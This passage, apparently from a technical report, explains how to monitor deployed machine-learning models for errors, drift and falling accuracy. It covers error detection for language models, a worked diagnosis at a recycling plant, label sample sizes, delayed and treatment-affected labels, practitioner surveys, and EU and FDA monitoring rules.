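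Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors in language models by asking each question 16 times. They called a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if all 16 answers had the same meaning. In larger Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between runs were much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors was about the same or slightly higher. Self-consistent errors are therefore likely to make up a larger share of a better model's mistakes.

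The team tested how well several methods separate wrong answers from right ones, for four models and two sets of questions. The table averages the AUCs over all eight combinations:

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.89 | 0.75 |
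| Same, with a second model's internal activity added | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition, because the entropy is zero when all the answers agree, and no right answer can score lower. The other methods don't depend on repeated answers, but they also did worse on self-consistent errors.

The last row is Tan and colleagues' remedy, which relies on their finding that different models seldom share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, and train a small classifier to recognise wrong answers from the second model's internal activity. They then take a weighted average of this classifier's score and the score from a similar classifier for the first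 model.

Some of the improvement comes from using a larger second model. In one test on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier for that model had an AUC of 0.825, and adding a three-billion-parameter model from the same family raised it only to 0.836. The classifier for Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874 by itself. These results suggest that the method could work for a commercial model that provides only text, if the operator can run a large public model and has labelled answers for training. Tan and colleagues don't draw this conclusion.

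*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) checks a model's answers by rephrasing the question and using a second model, without looking inside either model. In the paper's example, a model repeatedly answers that 3,691 is not a prime number, claiming that it is divisible by 7 and 13, or by 7 and 19. The number is prime, and the same model answers correctly when asked whether the number's only factors are itself and one. Rephrasing the question would therefore catch an error that repeating it would miss.

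The method achieved an AUC of 99.4% on one of two sets of yes-or-no questions and 97.0% on the other. The set about prime numbers was too easy a test because every number in it was prime and every wrong answer was "no", so a checker that rejected every "no" would have scored 100%. On open-ended questions, the method scored 88.0% and 77.2%, which was 13.8 and 6.7 percentage points higher than repeating the question alone. Comparing two models still can't reveal a misconception that both learned from their training text.

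## How do the checks fit together in a working deployment?

Contradictory answers prove that a network makes errors, but they don't reveal the cause. An operator who receives complaints needs to know the cause, because a software fault, an inflated validation score and a distribution shift each need a different repair. The checks that need no labels are a sensible place to start, because they take little effort and can rule out some causes.

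### A worked diagnosis

In a hypothetical recycling plant, a network sorts photographs of waste into plastic, glass, metal and paper. The developers chose it from 50 candidates because it had the highest score, 92%, on a validation set of 10,000 images. The plant has four conveyor belts, each of which has its own camera and carries a quarter of the waste. Six months after release, staff complain that plastic keeps ending up with the glass.

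The operator starts with a replay test, running 300 stored validation images through the live system. All 300 outputs match the saved ones, so a fault that changes at least 1% of answers is unlikely. The test could still miss an intermittent fault, or one that occurs before an image reaches the system, such as a dirty lens.

Next, the operator runs the model twice on 1,000 live images, then on mirrored copies of them. The two runs on the original images give identical answers. Mirroring changes the answer for 9% of the live images, compared with 4% of the validation images. At least one answer is wrong in each pair that disagrees, so at least 4.5% of the answers on the live pairs are wrong. The operator already expected an error rate of 8%, so this doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen.

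A drift test shows that the network's class probabilities differ clearly between live and validation images, and that it predicts "glass" more often on the live ones. The plant may be receiving more glass, which could be harmless, or the network may be mistaking more plastic for glass.

To find out, two employees label 213 randomly chosen live images. The network got 28 wrong, so its live accuracy is about 87%, plus or minus 4.5 percentage points. The employees also relabel some validation images without seeing the original labels, and they mostly agree with them, which suggests that stricter labelling doesn't explain the drop.

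Leest, Raibulet and colleagues note in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) that failures often affect only some kinds of input and don't show up in overall figures. The operator therefore splits the 213 images by belt. The network got 147 of 160 right on the first three belts (92%) but only 38 of 53 on the fourth (72%). It had scored 91% on validation images from the fourth belt, so images from that belt weren't always harder for it.

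The operator still doesn't know whether the developers overfitted to the validation set when they chose among 50 networks. The plant has kept some images from the original collection that nobody has used. The employees label 1,000 of these, and the network gets 91% right. The total drop now splits into two parts:

92% − 87% = (92% − 91%) + (91% − 87%)

The first part is the adaptivity gap and the second is the distribution gap, each mixed with sampling error. The first is 1 point, plus or minus 1.9, so there may be no overfitting. The second is 4 points, plus or minus 4.9, so these two scores alone don't prove a shift either. The evidence from the fourth belt is much stronger, because a 20-point difference between belts is very unlikely to be chance.

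The plant replaced the fourth belt's camera a month ago. To check whether the new camera is the cause, the operator photographs 200 items from that belt with both the old and the new camera. The network gets 182 right with the old camera and 146 with the new one. The items are the same, so a change in the waste can't explain the difference.

Other results would have pointed to other causes:

| Check | If it finds a difference | If it finds none |
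|---|---|---|
| Replay stored inputs | Software or hardware fault, or a changed network | Intermittent faults and faults in the camera remain possible |
| Repeat identical live inputs | Software fault or random sampling | A fault may still give the same wrong answer every time |
| Alter live inputs | Some answers are wrong, for an unknown reason | The network may be consistently wrong |
| Compare live and reference inputs | Shift, harmful or harmless | Overfitting, concept shift or a small shift |
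| Label a random live sample | Lower accuracy from shift, overfitting, a fault or stricter labelling | Complaints may concern a rare kind of input |
| Compare subgroups | Local shift or fault | Overfitting or a shift that affects all inputs |
| Score fresh source data | Overfitting, or a fresh set that is harder | Shift, if live accuracy is lower |

There can be more than one cause. If the fresh images had scored 89%, the operator would have had to deal with both overfitting and the camera.

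### How many labels to collect

The operator chose 213 labels because that is about enough to detect a fall from 92% to 87%. The calculation allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, which statisticians call 80% *power*. For a fall from p₀ to p₁, the number of labels is

n = ( (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) )²

The constants come from the bell curve, 1.645 for the one-sided 5% level and 0.842 for 80% power. With p₀ = 0.92 and p₁ = 0.87, the top of the fraction is 0.446 + 0.283 = 0.729. Dividing by 0.05 gives 14.6, and squaring that gives 213. The operator concludes that accuracy has fallen if at least 24 of the 213 answers are wrong. (Errors come in whole numbers, so the real false-alarm rate is nearer 6%.)

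Smaller falls need far more labels:

| Accuracy falls from 92% to | Random labels needed |
|---|---|
| 82% | 60 |
| 87% | 213 |
| 90% | 1,221 |
| 91% | 4,721 |

The formula treats the 92% validation score as exact. This is reasonable with 10,000 validation images, but with only 1,000 the score would have its own margin of error of 1.7 points, and the operator would need more live labels.

Checking a rare subgroup with a random sample of all images requires a lot of labeling. If crushed bottles make up 2% of the waste, the operator would have to label about 10,650 images to get 213 crushed bottles. Sampling the subgroup directly requires far fewer labels, but it is only possible if the system records which images belong to the subgroup.

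Suppose a subgroup makes up 5% of images and accuracy on it falls from 92% to 52%. Overall accuracy then falls by two points, and detecting that drop takes labels for 1,221 randomly chosen images. But the operator could instead label 12 images from the subgroup and raise an alarm at four or more errors. This would detect the subgroup's drop about 91% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. As with drift alarms, an operator who checks many subgroups needs a stricter rule.

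Labeling only the answers that a monitor has flagged saves labels but gives a biased estimate of accuracy. Suppose that 870 of 1,000 live answers are right, and the monitor flags 150, of which 72 are right. The flagged answers alone would give an estimate of 48% instead of 87%. A decline could also go unnoticed. If the monitor started to flag 300 of every 1,000 answers, and accuracy stayed the same among both flagged and unflagged answers, overall accuracy would fall to 80%, but accuracy on flagged answers would still be 48%.

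Labelling random samples of both flagged and unflagged answers, then weighting each group's accuracy by its share of all answers, removes the bias. In the example, 48% of the flagged answers and 93.9% of the others are right, so overall accuracy is 0.15 × 48% + 0.85 × 93.9% = 87%. This method can also require fewer labels. If about 27% of the labels go to flagged answers, 200 labels estimate accuracy as precisely as about 290 from a simple random sample.

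### Late labels

The plant's employees can label a photograph in seconds, but a bank must wait until a loan ends to get its final label. Labels that arrive sooner are a biased sample because some outcomes take longer to confirm than others.

Suppose a bank approves 1,000 one-year loans because its network predicts that the borrowers will repay. Fifty borrowers will eventually default, 20 of them within the first three months, so the predictions are 95% accurate. After three months, the bank would measure 98% accuracy if it counted every loan that hasn't yet defaulted as a success, but 0% if it counted only loans with a final outcome, because nobody has finished repaying.

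The bank can compare loans at the same age instead. If 20 in 1,000 loans used to default within three months and 30 in 1,000 of the newest ones do, the bank has a warning nine months before the final labels arrive. The warning could be false if the newest borrowers are defaulting sooner but not more often.

### Predictions that change the outcome

In a hospital, the label itself may depend on the prediction. Suppose a network warns staff about 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 60 of those 100 and 20 of the other 900 would deteriorate. The staff treat the 100 patients and prevent half of the expected deteriorations:

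| | No one acts on the warnings | Staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Share of warnings that look correct | 60% | 30% |
| Share of deteriorating patients flagged | 75% | 60% |

The network's predictions are the same in both columns, but it looks much worse when its warnings lead to successful treatment. If treatment always worked, every warning would look like a false alarm. A risk monitor using these labels would raise an alarm because of the successful treatment. Retraining on the same labels could be dangerous, because the new network might learn that such patients are at low risk and stop flagging them.

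Acting on a model's predictions can also make them look more accurate than they are. If doctors run extra tests on flagged patients, they will find illnesses in those patients that they miss in everyone else.

A hospital can avoid both effects by running the network before release without showing staff its warnings, as Dutta and colleagues did with the Epic Sepsis Model. Once staff see the warnings, the cleanest method is to withhold a few at random and record what happens to those patients, but that is hard to justify unless it is unclear whether the warnings help. Doctors could instead judge each warning when it appears, before treatment takes effect, though the warning may influence their judgement.

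### How organisations monitor

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) reports practitioners' views on monitoring. The team wrote it for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it as NIST AI 800-4. In April and May 2025, the team held three workshops with about 200 outside experts, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and the team also reviewed 87 papers.

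Participants struggled to detect drift and declining performance, and one asked how to tell when a model has become stale. They also lacked good labelled data to score live outputs against. Some asked whether anyone had established a baseline before release, and others wanted agreed thresholds for when a change should trigger a review. If nobody saved the original inputs and results, a team cannot run a replay test or make a comparison with the validation score.

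Many participants complained about the lack of standards. They said it is often unclear what to monitor, which tools to trust and what to do when a monitor finds an anomaly. They also mentioned cost, privacy and the difficulty of collecting logs from systems spread across many machines. One warned that pop-up surveys mostly get replies from unhappy users, which would bias an accuracy estimate in the same way as labelling only flagged answers. Another asked how monitoring for drift should change when people act quickly on what the monitors find.

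The report documents what practitioners find hard, but it doesn't show how common each problem is or which monitors work. It also focuses on generative AI, though Rao and colleagues think its ideas are relevant to other kinds of machine learning.

Leest and colleagues reviewed 94 studies on using information about the wider system to interpret alarms. In their example, a sudden drop in a website's visits from younger users sets off a drift alarm. The operator can wait if an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers caused the drop, but has to retrain the network if a competitor's sale caused it, or repair the data pipeline if the data format changed. Engineers have to check error logs, marketing plans and market news to find the cause.

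Companies often do this informally. Leest and colleagues describe engineers who set rules by personal judgement, such as an alarm when the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%. These engineers record the rules only in chat messages or private notes, so when one of them leaves, the reason for a rule may be lost.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 academic publications and 36 industry sources, such as blogs and white papers. It concludes that researchers often overlook the problems practitioners face, and that few monitoring tools are automated and easy to adapt.

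There is more advice on monitoring than measured results from real programmes. Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier review that found little evidence or practical guidance on monitoring AI in healthcare. The two live studies of the updated Epic Sepsis Model, in Massachusetts and at four health systems, are an exception. They show that hospitals can measure live performance at scale, but they don't show how quickly a permanent monitor would catch a decline or how many false alarms it would raise.

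### What the law requires in the European Union

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. They must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation.

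The European Union changed the timetable in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus regulation. The rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Article 72 will have little practical effect before these dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension, because the dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready.

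The Act covers high-risk systems released before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore release a credit-scoring network in November 2027 and stay exempt from the monitoring duty until it changes the design significantly. The transitional rule doesn't specify whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

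Article 72 doesn't specify how many labels to collect, which tests to run or how far accuracy may fall. The European Commission was due to adopt a legally binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. Under the Omnibus, it must instead publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Makers of medical devices and some other products can add the required elements to the monitoring plans they already have under other EU laws.

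### The position of the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI-enabled medical devices but has been slower to set expectations for monitoring them. Manufacturers of any medical device must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but these reports don't measure a network's accuracy. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their use, including monitoring after release. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the FDA's device centre still planned to issue a final version. The FDA has put that version on its B-list of planned guidance, which has lower priority than its A-list.

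The FDA acknowledged in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. The agency asked manufacturers and hospitals which measures they use, what triggers a closer check and how they respond when performance falls. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025, and the FDA states that the document is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The agency sought views on monitoring again in August 2026, in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

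The FDA already has final guidance on *predetermined change control plans*, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as the device remains safe and effective. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a plan includes performance requirements for the changes, but the August 2025 guidance on what a plan should contain is not binding.

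The FDA may rely more on monitoring if it relaxes its checks before release. Commissioner Makary announced plans for a less restrictive approach to AI and stressed monitoring after release (Mondaq, *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products*, 2026). AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).
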